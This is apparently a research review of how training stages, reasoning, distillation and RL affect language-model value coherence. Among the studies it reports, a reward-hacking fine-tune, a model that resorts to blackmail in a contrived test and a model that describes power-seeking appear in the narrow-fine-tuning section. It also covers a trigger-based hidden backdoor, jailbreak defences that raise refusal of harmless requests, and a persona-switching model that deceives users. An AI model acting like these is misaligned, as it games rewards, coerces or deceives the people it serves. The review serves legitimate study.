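| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 32.9 |
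| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 17.3 |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns. With reasoning on, Nano and Standard were level, although Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano*, lists Standard's prices at about 12 times Nano's. Two much smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 60.0% and Ministral 3B at 58.2%, also matched GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not depend primarily on the number of parameters, and present this as evidence against Mazeika and colleagues. However, three sizes from one family can't establish much, and without reasoning both larger models beat Nano comfortably.

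Larger models were better at ranking the rungs. GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning got 99.4% of direct comparisons right, while Ministral 3B got 90.8%, the lowest figure in the study. But the larger model's advantage did not carry over to its choices against the fixed alternatives, at least as measured by strict monotonicity.

Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models tested with and without it, but the large gains are all in the GPT-5.4 family. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 76.0% to 80.1% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super from 71.9% to 74.0%, while GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. With reasoning on, the GPT-5.4 models could write at most 150 or 200 tokens, while the others could write up to 3,000. If OpenAI's limit includes hidden reasoning, some replies may have been cut off before giving an answer. The researchers dropped replies they couldn't parse, which would weight the score towards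 questions the model found easy.

Part of the gain from reasoning may also come from flatter curves, because a flat curve scores 100%. For example, a model that always chooses the alternative has a win rate of 0 on every rung, and a model that always answers "A" has a win rate of 0.5 on every rung, so both would get a perfect score. The researchers also report how often a statistical test (Jonckheere–Terpstra) finds an upward trend in a curve, which a flat curve doesn't have. That rate fell in all three GPT-5.4 models when reasoning was switched on, from 86.1% to 76.8% in Nano, 82.3% to 70.0% in Mini and 77.2% to 66.3% in Standard. Across the 16 configurations, the score and the rate of upward trends have a correlation of about −0.54.

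Opus 4.6 with reasoning on has the highest strict monotonicity and the lowest rate of upward trends, 58.0%. Flat curves can be coherent. For example, a model that values saving a life above a household appliance of any quality will choose the life at every rung. But a model is unlikely to fail on such a one-sided choice, so a model with many of them has an easier test than one whose choices are close.

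Ajayi and colleagues argue that reasoning brings out values already in the model rather than creating them. Their evidence is that reasoning helped least in the subjects where models were least coherent. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 Standard went from 7% to 10% on religion and from 56% to 90% on life and species. But the pattern reversed across model sizes, where Nano started lowest and gained most, even when the gain is measured in odds. The subject scores also come from few ladders, since only one of the 100 concerns religion and four concern life and species.

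### What the base model's 10.1% measures

GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has 355 billion parameters. Its developers released both the base model and the finished one, which they call a hybrid because it can answer directly or reason first. The technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), states that the base model was trained without instruction data. It is therefore a cleaner example of a base model than Olmo 3, whose last pretraining phases included example instructions.

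Ajayi and colleagues write on their project page that the gap between Base and Hybrid offers "strong support" for the view that a base model is a superposition of many personas, from which post-training selects. In its simplest form, this mixture account predicts the opposite. If every character in the mixture prefers more happiness to less, each one's win rate rises along the ladder. The model's win rate is a weighted average of theirs, so with fixed weights it rises too. A mixture of coherent characters who agree on which rungs are better would therefore pass the test, even if they disagreed strongly about other things, such as alligators.

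A mixture of characters can fail only if the characters disagree about the order of the rungs or their weights change from rung to rung. Disagreement is plausible for the 29 ladders about American politics, where one character may see an improvement and another a decline. The weights could also change because each rung is worded differently, and the wording may suggest a different speaker. Suppose two equally weighted characters choose a rung 90% and 10% of the time, for a combined 50%. They choose the next rung 92% and 12% of the time, but its wording moves the weights to 45% and 55%. The combined win rate falls to 48%, even though each character chooses the new rung more often. Either explanation could hold for GLM-4.5, but a low score alone can't show that it does.

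The scoring is a more basic problem. The researchers ran the other models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer, and counted the choices. Ten repeats of a question with the options in the same order should nearly always give the same answer, so most win rates will be 0, 0.5 (when swapping the order changes the choice) or 1. For the base model, they read the probability it gave to each letter, which can take any value, so a win rate can fall by a tiny amount. The two invented curves below show how much this matters.

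| Measure | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.41, 0.44, 0.43, 0.52, 0.58, 0.61, 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | Passes | Fails |
| Isotonic R² (fit of the closest curve that never reverses direction) | 1 | 0.999 |
| Rank correlation with the order of the rungs (Kendall's τ-b) | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Best possible AUC when predicting choices from the rung | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Result if counted as choices at temperature 0 | Passes | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, which passes |

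The second curve fails because it falls by one percentage point. It would have passed if the researchers had counted the model's choices, assuming that the model gives the same probabilities in both orders. The first curve passes although it doesn't separate the bottom three rungs from one another, or the top three. To pass, a curve must go six steps in a row without a fall. If the steps were independent, a model that went the right way 68% of the time would score about 10%, and one that did so 96% of the time would score about 80%.

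The other results for GLM-4.5 suggest that the base model's curves are mostly of the second kind.

| Measure | Base | Hybrid, reasoning off | Hybrid, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | 10.1% | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Isotonic R² | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| Curves with a significant upward trend | 87.4% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Held-out AUC | 79.4% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Held-out AUC with rungs shuffled | 59.2% | 69.8% | 69.3% |

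The base model is ahead on two of the measures. It scores so low on the strict test because its curves often drop, though most of the drops appear to be small. Curves that pass have an R² of 1, so for the overall average to be 0.964, the 90% that fail must average about 0.96. A curve that goes both up and down and contains only the values 0, 0.5 and 1 can't have an R² above 0.92, so counted choices restricted to those values could not produce this average, but small dips in graded curves could. The same arithmetic gives an average of about 0.79 for the Hybrid's failing curves with reasoning off, if flat curves count as 1. The Hybrid's curves seldom drop, but the drops are large.

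In an appendix, the researchers instead say that a high R² with a low pass rate indicates a strong trend in the wrong direction, and they give the base model as an example. Their R² takes the better of a rising and a falling fit, so a curve that fell steadily would score 1. But they define the trend test as detecting only rising preference, and it found a rise in 87.4% of the base model's curves. If the test works as they describe, most of those curves can't be falling. The test needs individual choices, which the base model never made, so the researchers must have converted its probabilities into counts, and the 87.4% depends on how they did it.

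The AUC figures are the main evidence that the base model is worse at something. For each ladder, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts a choice from the rung and the alternative, then tested it on held-out pairs. The AUC is the chance that the regression scores a trial in which the model chose the rung higher than one in which it chose the alternative, so guessing would give 50%. The base model has a lower AUC, meaning its choices are harder to predict. But a model whose probabilities stay near 50% will always have a low AUC, however orderly those probabilities are, as the second invented curve shows. The base model would have a lower AUC if it were less decisive, and sharpening, learning the answer format and persona selection could each make it more decisive.

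The supplementary material defines several measures, most of which would suit the comparison better. One counts a fall only when the 95% confidence intervals of two neighbouring win rates don't overlap, so it would ignore a drop from 0.44 to 0.43. Another calls a curve erratic only if the model's clear preference switches sides more than once. Rank correlations, as in the table of invented curves, are also little affected by small dips. A fourth measure simulates new sets of trials from the observed win rates and counts how often the simulated curve never falls. This would help little, because twenty trials per rung are noisy enough that even a gently rising curve would usually show a fall. The results tables don't give any of these measures for any model.

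A fair comparison would take little work. The researchers could convert the base model's probabilities into choices by taking the more probable letter in each order, which needs no new runs. They could also read the Hybrid's letter probabilities with reasoning off, since its weights are public. If the gap stayed near 70 points with both models scored the same way, it would be the strongest evidence so far that post-training makes a model's preferences more coherent.

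They would also need the base model's direct comparisons between rungs, which they couldn't collect because the processors were unavailable. Without these, a fall in the base model's win rate might mean only that it doesn't distinguish between the rungs. The base model probably also had trouble with the format, since it was prompted to answer "A" or "B" with no worked examples.

Even a fair comparison of Base and Hybrid would not identify which part of post-training is responsible, because the gap between them includes every stage after pretraining. Zhipu first trained the pretrained model on whole code repositories, synthetic reasoning and simulated agent work, along with instruction data, according to the report. It then trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and chat, partly by reinforcement learning on checkable results, and combined them by training the base model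 on their outputs. A final round of reinforcement learning used rules, human preferences and AI judges.

### Small models that learned from large ones

A test of the effect of size should use small models that are the product of less pretraining than the large ones. But developers make many small models by distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher", so the student benefits from the data and compute used to train the teacher. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the effect of size hard to investigate.

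At least one of their models, Ministral 3B, was made by shrinking a larger one. *Ministral 3* (2026), by Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues at the French company Mistral, describes the process. The Mistral team started with Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, removed its less important parts to get a 14-billion-parameter model, and trained that to match the original's probabilities. They repeated the process to reach 8 billion and then 3 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter base model scores 70.7% on MMLU, against 81.0% for the 24-billion-parameter original. Each model took 1 to 3 trillion tokens to train, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3.

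The student can also inherit effects of the teacher's post-training. During instruction tuning, the Ministral models learned to match the probabilities of Mistral Medium 3, a stronger model. Liu and colleagues found that a preference-tuned teacher was always substantially better than one without preference tuning, and that the advantage remained after the student's own preference tuning. If preference tuning affects coherence, then Ministral 3B got some of that effect from its teacher, and its 58.2% partly reflects the training of a stronger model.

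Distillation can carry over the effects of reasoning. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a model that makes decisions in a single step, without writing out any reasoning. Its developers trained it on the outputs of teacher models. Where a teacher was at least 80% confident without reasoning, they used its direct answer, and otherwise they averaged its answer probabilities from before and after reasoning. A model trained this way could make choices with reasoning off that resemble a larger model's choices with reasoning on.

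It is unclear whether any of this applies to GPT-5.4. *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4 mini and nano for Coding, Automation, and Multimodal Tasks* (Ticong, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the smaller models inherit many of GPT-5.4's strengths, which suggests distillation but doesn't establish it. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation makes a student model's values more coherent, which would explain why Mini scored higher than Standard. But Nano is just as likely as Mini to be distilled, and without reasoning it scored far below both, which counts against the conjecture.

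If distillation does pass on coherence, it would make small models more coherent than expected for their size and hide some of the effect of scale. A study that found no trend with size among distilled models would then be weak evidence about models trained from scratch.

The Ministral 3 release contains most of the crossed design that the scaling studies lacked. It has three sizes, each with a base, an instruction-following and a reasoning version, and all nine models are public. Every size descends from the same parent, so distillation would contribute roughly the same amount to each. But pretraining data and compute would not vary with the number of parameters in the usual way. The recipes also differ slightly, since the 3B reasoning model needed an extra teacher to stop it from repeating itself. Running the ladder test on the existing 3B model cost $2.40, so money is not much of an obstacle.

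### The same weights, with and without reasoning

Switching reasoning on or off changes what a model does before it answers but not its parameters. GLM-4.5, for example, uses the same weights in both modes. During the final instruction tuning, its developers mixed examples that contained full reasoning with examples that had none, so that the model learned to do either. The examples came from the expert models, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and agent tasks, so that training may have contributed indirectly to the 79.5% result with reasoning off.

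Comparing the two modes can therefore show whether a model's choices become more coherent when it reasons first, but not whether training a model to reason makes it more coherent, because the model has had that training in both modes. An experiment on that question would compare two models made from the same base, one with reinforcement learning on checkable results and one without, and run each with reasoning off and on. If the training itself mattered, the model that had it would score higher even with reasoning off.

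## Which post-training builds consistency, and which breaks it

The effect of post-training on consistency depends heavily on the data. A short extra round of training on unusual examples can make a consistent assistant contradict itself, as Graham and colleagues showed in October 2026 with copies of GPT-4.1 that differ only in that round.

### Contradictions after narrow training

The test has 175 questions on subjects such as high-stakes advice, AI safety, the model's own nature and delusions that a user wants confirmed. In one question, a user who has drunk four beers in two hours asks the model to agree that it is fine to drive home. The model may answer in any way, and twenty refusals count as perfectly consistent.

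The researchers collected 20 answers to each question and gave them all to a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which sorted them into groups so that only compatible answers shared a group. They then calculated the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all 20 answers are compatible, H is 0. If one answer contradicts the other 19, H is about 0.20 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and five equal groups give 1.61. Raising e to the power H converts this to an effective number of positions, which is 1.2 for the single stray answer and 5 for the five equal groups.

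The commercial models' average of 1.06 positions corresponds to 0.06 nats. A model would score about that if it gave one stray answer on 30% of the questions and no stray answers on the rest. The result doesn't seem to depend much on the judge. When the judge sorted the same answers again in a different order, its verdict on whether they contained one position or several matched its first verdict 92% of the time. The verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, matched the judge's equally often.

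Narrow fine-tunes are models trained further on one kind of example. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws, on answers that exploit a scoring rule instead of doing the task, on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, on toilet humour, and on economics answers that lean left or right. These copies scored between 0.10 and 0.85 nats higher on average. The insecure-code model, which gave the five incompatible identities, reached 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions per question. Asked whether it differed from a standard assistant, it said in one run that it could generate malware and in another that its purpose was writing romance.

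Testing only what a model says about its own identity can miss this kind of incoherence. The researchers who first created the Hitler model asked for its name, its parents' names and its birthplace, and reported that it had adopted a Hitler persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" The model brings up Hitler in many contexts, whoever is speaking, so the training doesn't seem to have selected a character.

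The fine-tunes also did badly on the factual questions with added cues, such as a promised reward. The researchers split the entropy of the pooled answers into two parts:

total spread = spread between framings + average spread within one framing

Where contradictions were common, several times more of them arose between answers to the same wording than from changes in the cues. A study that compared only one answer per wording would therefore wrongly attribute these contradictions to the cues.

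### What restored consistency

Two of the least consistent models also got worse at GSM8K, a set of school math problems on which GPT-4.1 scores 94%. The researchers tried to repair three of the models by adding reasoning to the training examples, which originally gave short, direct answers.

| Training examples | GSM8K score | GSM8K score with reasoning added | Fall in entropy from adding reasoning (nats) |
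|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 78% | 93% | 0.27 |
| Exploited scoring rules | 74% | 85% | 0.33 |
| Facts matching Hitler | 95% | 95% | 0.16 |

Graham and colleagues say they can't separate lost ability from incoherence in the models whose scores fell, but the table partly separates the two. With reasoning added, the insecure-code model recovered almost all of its mathematical ability, yet its entropy was still about 0.62 nats, ten times the commercial average. The Hitler model lost no ability but was still inconsistent.

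Mixing in ordinary data worked better. When half the examples were harmless, the economics models were as consistent as GPT-4.1. On the persona selection account, the ordinary examples are evidence for the usual assistant and offset the evidence for other characters. The mixture might also have weakened whatever the narrow examples taught, which would make the recovery less interesting. The researchers ran few trials and didn't try the one-to-one mixture on the insecure-code model.

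Mixing in ordinary data can also leave the problem hidden. Another copy of GPT-4.1 was trained on mostly normal answers, with Hitler answers only after a trigger. When the trigger was present, this model still confused itself with the user.

It is less clear whether the tone of the examples matters. The paper's main text reports that rewriting the economics answers in the style of an AI assistant had no discernible effect on consistency. But an appendix on the irrelevant-cue test lists the rewritten versions among the remedies that worked and describes them as just as stable as commercial models.

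The paper calls GPT-4.1 the "base" model, but it is a finished commercial assistant. The results therefore show what happens when new post-training conflicts with earlier post-training, not what narrow examples would do to a model trained only to predict text. The conflict is visible in some answers. When asked about unintended goals, the insecure-code model described a desire for power in one run, and in another it described breaking rules to make the world a better place. Graham and colleagues suggest that the second kind of answer comes from the old harmless tendencies blending with the new malicious ones.

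They also concede that their idea of when a model should be consistent largely matches what companies train chat models to do. Developers work hard on drink-driving, self-copying and sycophancy, so the commercial models' scores may reflect post-training on these subjects. It is unknown whether the same models would be as consistent on subjects that developers ignored.

Narrow fine-tunes are also an extreme case. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training biases a model's internal activity so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject of the training data. Commercial post-training uses a far broader mixture of data, which may be one reason it doesn't have the same effect.

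### Which stage sets a model's values

If the mixture of training data matters, the stage at which the model is trained on it may matter too. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four 3-to-8-billion-parameter base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through instruction tuning and then preference tuning. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training), they asked 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They collected five answers to each question and had GPT-4o estimate whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

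Instruction tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. Although neither dataset was meant to teach values, the researchers classified 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones as supportive. Part of the early jump in neutral answers may come from the model learning to answer questions at all.

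The researchers report that preference tuning on two popular datasets did little to change these values. They attribute this to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair differ mostly in style and length, and seldom in the view they express. To test this, they built pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it, then trained models to prefer the supportive one. The table shows the change in the share of supportive answers on immigration for three methods: PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with an earlier version of itself.

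| Method | Ordinary preference pairs (UltraFeedback) | Pairs built to favour support |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

Only DPO fits the explanation well. (One sentence in the paper describes 0.53 as the level reached, but the paper defines the measure as a change.) The other two methods moved the model at least as much with ordinary pairs as with pairs that disagreed about immigration. On climate change, SimPO with ordinary pairs raised the supportive share by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration during instruction tuning.

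When the researchers reversed the pairs so that DPO rewarded opposition, which was rare after instruction tuning, the model moved only partway toward opposition. Because DPO works relative to the model's starting probabilities, it strengthens a view more easily than it overturns one.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a forum post from a research training programme, found a similar but larger role for DPO in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. It ranked 265 values at five stages of training, using 43,960 requests that each force an implicit choice between two values. The rankings changed most during the final round of instruction tuning and during DPO, and least during the reinforcement learning that followed. Instruction tuning moved the model towards values such as trauma responsiveness, and DPO moved it back towards values such as luxury and sexual freedom. When the researchers swapped the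 preferred and rejected answers in a sample of the DPO data, the model became safer, and it changed more than it had with the original labels. Again, training changed the model more when it pushed in the direction that instruction tuning had already set.

These rankings partly measure how often a model refuses requests. The answers that most strongly favour certain values, such as respect for intellectual property, are often refusals, so a model that refuses more will appear to hold those values more strongly. The researchers wrote a second test without refusals, and many values still rose and fell together. A single shift in willingness to help with risky requests could therefore look like dozens of changes in values.

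Other studies measure which political side a model takes or which questions it gives way on. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used 297 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differed in the order of the training stages and the mix of political examples in each. After the first instruction tuning alone, mixtures of 0, 0.5 and 1 gave scores of 0.00, 0.51 and 0.98, and the researchers classified the three models as Republican, neutral and Democratic. We can't tell from the 0.51 score how coherent the neutral model is, because it could have taken each side on half of the questions, answered at random or had no preference.

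*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared the pattern of questions on which each checkpoint gives in to a user's opinion with the pattern in the released model, across 29 model families. The median similarity was 0.03 for base models. In the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families, it was 0.39 to 0.89 after instruction tuning and 0.78 to 0.97 after DPO. The total amount of giving in could rise or fall along the way. Post-training therefore determines which opinions can sway a model more than whether opinions can sway it. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the components carrying a user's opinion already exist in a base model. The stage at which the pattern forms varies between recipes, and in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2, most of it formed during reinforcement learning.

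One study found that the starting model matters more than the later training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a model of polite speech from cognitive science. Imagine that a friend asks about a terrible cake. The speaker chooses a remark u according to its total value,

U(u) = ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)

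where the three terms stand for giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about those two things. The weights ω describe how the speaker trades one off against another, and the researchers estimated them from a language model's choice of remarks. They trained two starting models on two preference datasets with two algorithms, which makes eight combinations. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Differences between the starting models persisted and mattered more than the choice of dataset or algorithm.

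In *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and Qian (2025) attribute these differences to the "base model and pretraining data". But they started from Qwen2.5-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Instruct, which their developers had already instruction-tuned. The persistent differences could therefore come from pretraining, from the two companies' post-training or from both. Bhatia and colleagues argue that instruction tuning sets values early and preference tuning seldom overturns them. If they are right, the same result would appear even if pretraining contributed nothing.

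### Answers written by an earlier model

Like distillation, instruction tuning can pass on another model's post-training, because developers often use an existing assistant to write the example answers. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and instruction tuning behaved much like the finished products on safety tests, though the team warns that this may not hold for other model families. A second Google DeepMind post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, traces some of the safety behaviour to the model that wrote the answers.

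The team instruction-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 requests from the Olmo 3 data and varied only the source of the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the trained model doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. With Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models, it showed less of both behaviors. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the 734 requests where an answer mentioned a date removed the doubts about the date, but deleting those requests had almost no effect.

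Persona selection may explain this. Gemini's remaining answers are still evidence of the character that wrote them, and that character doubts the date, so training on them still teaches the habit. An answer from another model does more to reduce the habit because it is evidence against that character. The team treats the results as mild evidence for this kind of account. However, it also found that a third trait, negative emotion when users keep rejecting an answer, depended on the requests and hardly on who wrote the answers. That is evidence against a single hidden "Gemini" character that accounts for all the traits.

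Instruction tuning may not be the original source of the values it gives a model. The assistant that wrote the training answers may have acquired its habits through reinforcement learning, and instruction tuning then passes them on.

### Training a character on purpose

Developers can also try to build a consistent persona directly. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of a technique that AI companies use without disclosing the full details. They began with about ten first-person statements describing a character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of requests while following the statements, and the smaller model they were training answered the same requests normally. They then used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers. Next, they had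 it write 10,000 reflections on its own character and hold 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained it on these too.

They did this for 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one, with instruction-tuned models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. To measure the result, they told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a judge identified the trait from the reply. About 25,000 such choices produced a ranking of around 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before character training and 0.87 after all three had trained on the loving character.

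Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and suspected that overlapping pretraining data was the cause. Here, the same post-training made the preferences of three models from different companies much more alike. Some of the increase may again come from reduced noise, since the trained models had stronger preferences, but stronger preferences alone couldn't have brought the underlying rankings together.

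Character training also made the persona harder to dislodge. The researchers started a conversation with an ordinary reply from the original model, had the trained model continue it, and used a classifier to identify the character from the continuation. On a scale where 1 is perfect identification, the classifier scored 0.66 to 0.84 across the three models with DPO alone, and 0.86 to 0.95 with the self-written data added.

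The paper's "coherence" results concern only the clarity of single replies, as judged by GLM 4.5 Air, which also wrote the in-character training answers. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges risks circularity. They didn't test whether the trained models contradict themselves when asked the same question twenty times, but the models and the 175 questions are public, so someone could. The malicious character would be the most informative to test, since it had a written description and thousands of pages of its own reflections, while the insecure-code model had to infer a character from its examples. If the malicious model proved consistent, the incoherence of narrow fine-tunes would come from how little their data specify, not from training a model to behave badly.

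### Training for the same answer

A model can be trained directly for consistency, without any description of a character. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe two methods in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In the first, they recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contained an irrelevant cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer. The second penalises the squared difference between the model's internal activity on the prompt with the cue and the original model's activity on the plain prompt, averaged over layers and over the words the two prompts share at the end.

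Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and training on the model's own replies did so without lowering its MMLU accuracy. The methods differed on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own replies cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. It answered 75.5% of these requests, averaged over two sets. Training on internal activity stopped far fewer jailbreaks, but the model then answered 88.3% of the harmless requests.

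Consistency training makes a model's answers more stable under rephrasing without teaching it a new view, since the target is the model's own original answer. It can therefore make a model consistently unsafe. To avoid that, Irpan and colleagues trained only on harmful requests that the model had refused when asked plainly.

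## What outcome-based reinforcement learning adds

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model only for correct results, whereas consistency training rewards it for repeating its own answers. Outcome-based training can still make a model give the same answer more often on the kind of problem it practises. Higher test scores don't show whether the model's values or its description of itself also become more coherent.

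### How the training works

The checking program gives each of the model's attempts a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. After each update, the adjusted model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. The quantity that the training tries to maximise is

J(θ) = E[r]

which is the average reward over all problems and attempts for a model with parameters θ.

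*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning. In the paper's own training runs, the model made eight attempts at each of 128 problems before every update. GRPO, the algorithm used to train most of the models studied, compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The update raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to this gap. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no gap, and the problem does not contribute to the update. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces at least one success in only about 8% of groups of eight, so behavior the model almost never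 produces already is hard to teach this way.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning narrows the spread of a model's answers. In an invented example, a model answers a problem correctly 25% of the time and otherwise gives one of three wrong answers. Each round of training triples the weight of the correct answer, then rescales the four probabilities to add up to 100%.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Wrong answer D | Chance that two attempts agree |
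|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 26% |
| After one round | 50% | 20% | 17% | 13% | 34% |
| After two rounds | 75% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 58% |
| After three rounds | 90% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 81% |

This is different from sharpening, which would have strengthened wrong answer B, the model's original favourite.

Now suppose that the model writes half of its attempts as a patient tutor and half as a sarcastic forum poster, and that both are right 25% of the time. The program checks only the final answer, so training helps both characters equally and the split between them stays even. If the tutor would legalise euthanasia and the poster would ban it, the model still gives each view half the time. Training has raised the model's repeat consistency on the maths problem from 26% to 81% but left it at 50% on euthanasia.

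The split changes if one character is better at maths. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, derived how much, using a simplified model in which each attempt has a style, such as a character's manner, and some styles lead to correct reasoning more often than others. For a given problem, the ideal result of the training is

new weight of a style ∝ old weight × [1 + (F − 1)μ]

where μ is how often attempts in that style were correct before training, and F is the factor by which training multiplies the weight of correct attempts. Three rounds of tripling make F equal to 27. If the tutor was right 40% of the time and the poster 10%, the terms in brackets are 11.4 and 3.6, and the tutor's share rises from 50% to 76%.

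However strong the training, the tutor's share of attempts at this problem can't exceed 80%, because as F grows, the ratio of the two characters' weights approaches the ratio of their success rates, 4 to 1. A character disappears only if it never finds the right answer. Real training might select more strongly, since all problems share the same parameters and a preference for the tutor learned on one problem could carry over to others. But selection weakens once both characters solve nearly every problem.

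The formula resembles the Bayes' rule version of persona selection, with success at the task replacing a developer's example answers. Selecting a character would also select its other views. If the tutor is selected for its algebra, the model will also come to favour legal euthanasia, although nobody rewarded that view.

### Three effects to tell apart

A model might look more coherent after outcome-based reinforcement learning because it succeeds at its tasks more reliably. If so, its responses should become more consistent on questions with checkable answers but vary as much as before on questions about itself or its values.

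Outcome-based reinforcement learning might also strengthen the assistant persona. In the usual chat format, the model writes its attempts in the assistant's turn, so rewarding a success could reinforce that persona along with the solution. If so, the model's self-descriptions and values should become steadier, including when a prompt or a long conversation pulls towards another character.

The remaining possibility is goal-directed behaviour that no persona explains. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could play Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it could usually play Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character would then be lying, because Bob tells the truth about what he knows and Alice never answers the question,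 but the system as a whole would deceive the user. The sign of such behaviour is an outcome that stays the same while the characters change, especially if they change exactly when it helps produce that outcome.

| Effect | Questions with a checkable answer | Questions about identity and values | When a prompt assigns another character |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable success | Steadier | As variable as before | The model adopts the character as readily as before |
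| Stronger assistant persona | Little change from this effect alone | Steadier | The assistant's views and manner show through |
| Goal pursuit outside any persona | Steadier | Could stay variable | Different characters work towards the same result, even one who would object to it |

### Solving problems before and after

The mathematics comparisons by Yue and colleagues isolate the effect of outcome-based reinforcement learning unusually well, because the training starts from a base model with no instruction tuning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known model made this way. For code and images, the models they compared had already been instruction-tuned.

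Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time is therefore almost certain to count as solved at k = 256.

The trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt. In one run on 2,000 competition problems, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell as training went on. On every benchmark, the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook the trained models. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

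The success rates on individual problems explain the reversal. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more of the Minerva problems nearly every time and fewer of them occasionally, and there were more that it never solved. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The model has also become more predictable on both problems. The chance that two attempts get the same mark rises from 58% to 82% on the first problem and from 96% to 100% on the second. A model can thus gain repeat consistency partly by giving up on problems it used to solve now and then. (Two failed attempts may still give different wrong answers, so the same mark doesn't guarantee the same answer.)

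Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's. Given many attempts at each problem, it still solved fewer problems than the base model. If the training had only made the model's next-token probabilities more extreme, raising the temperature should have roughly undone the effect, so the training must also have changed which solutions were likely.

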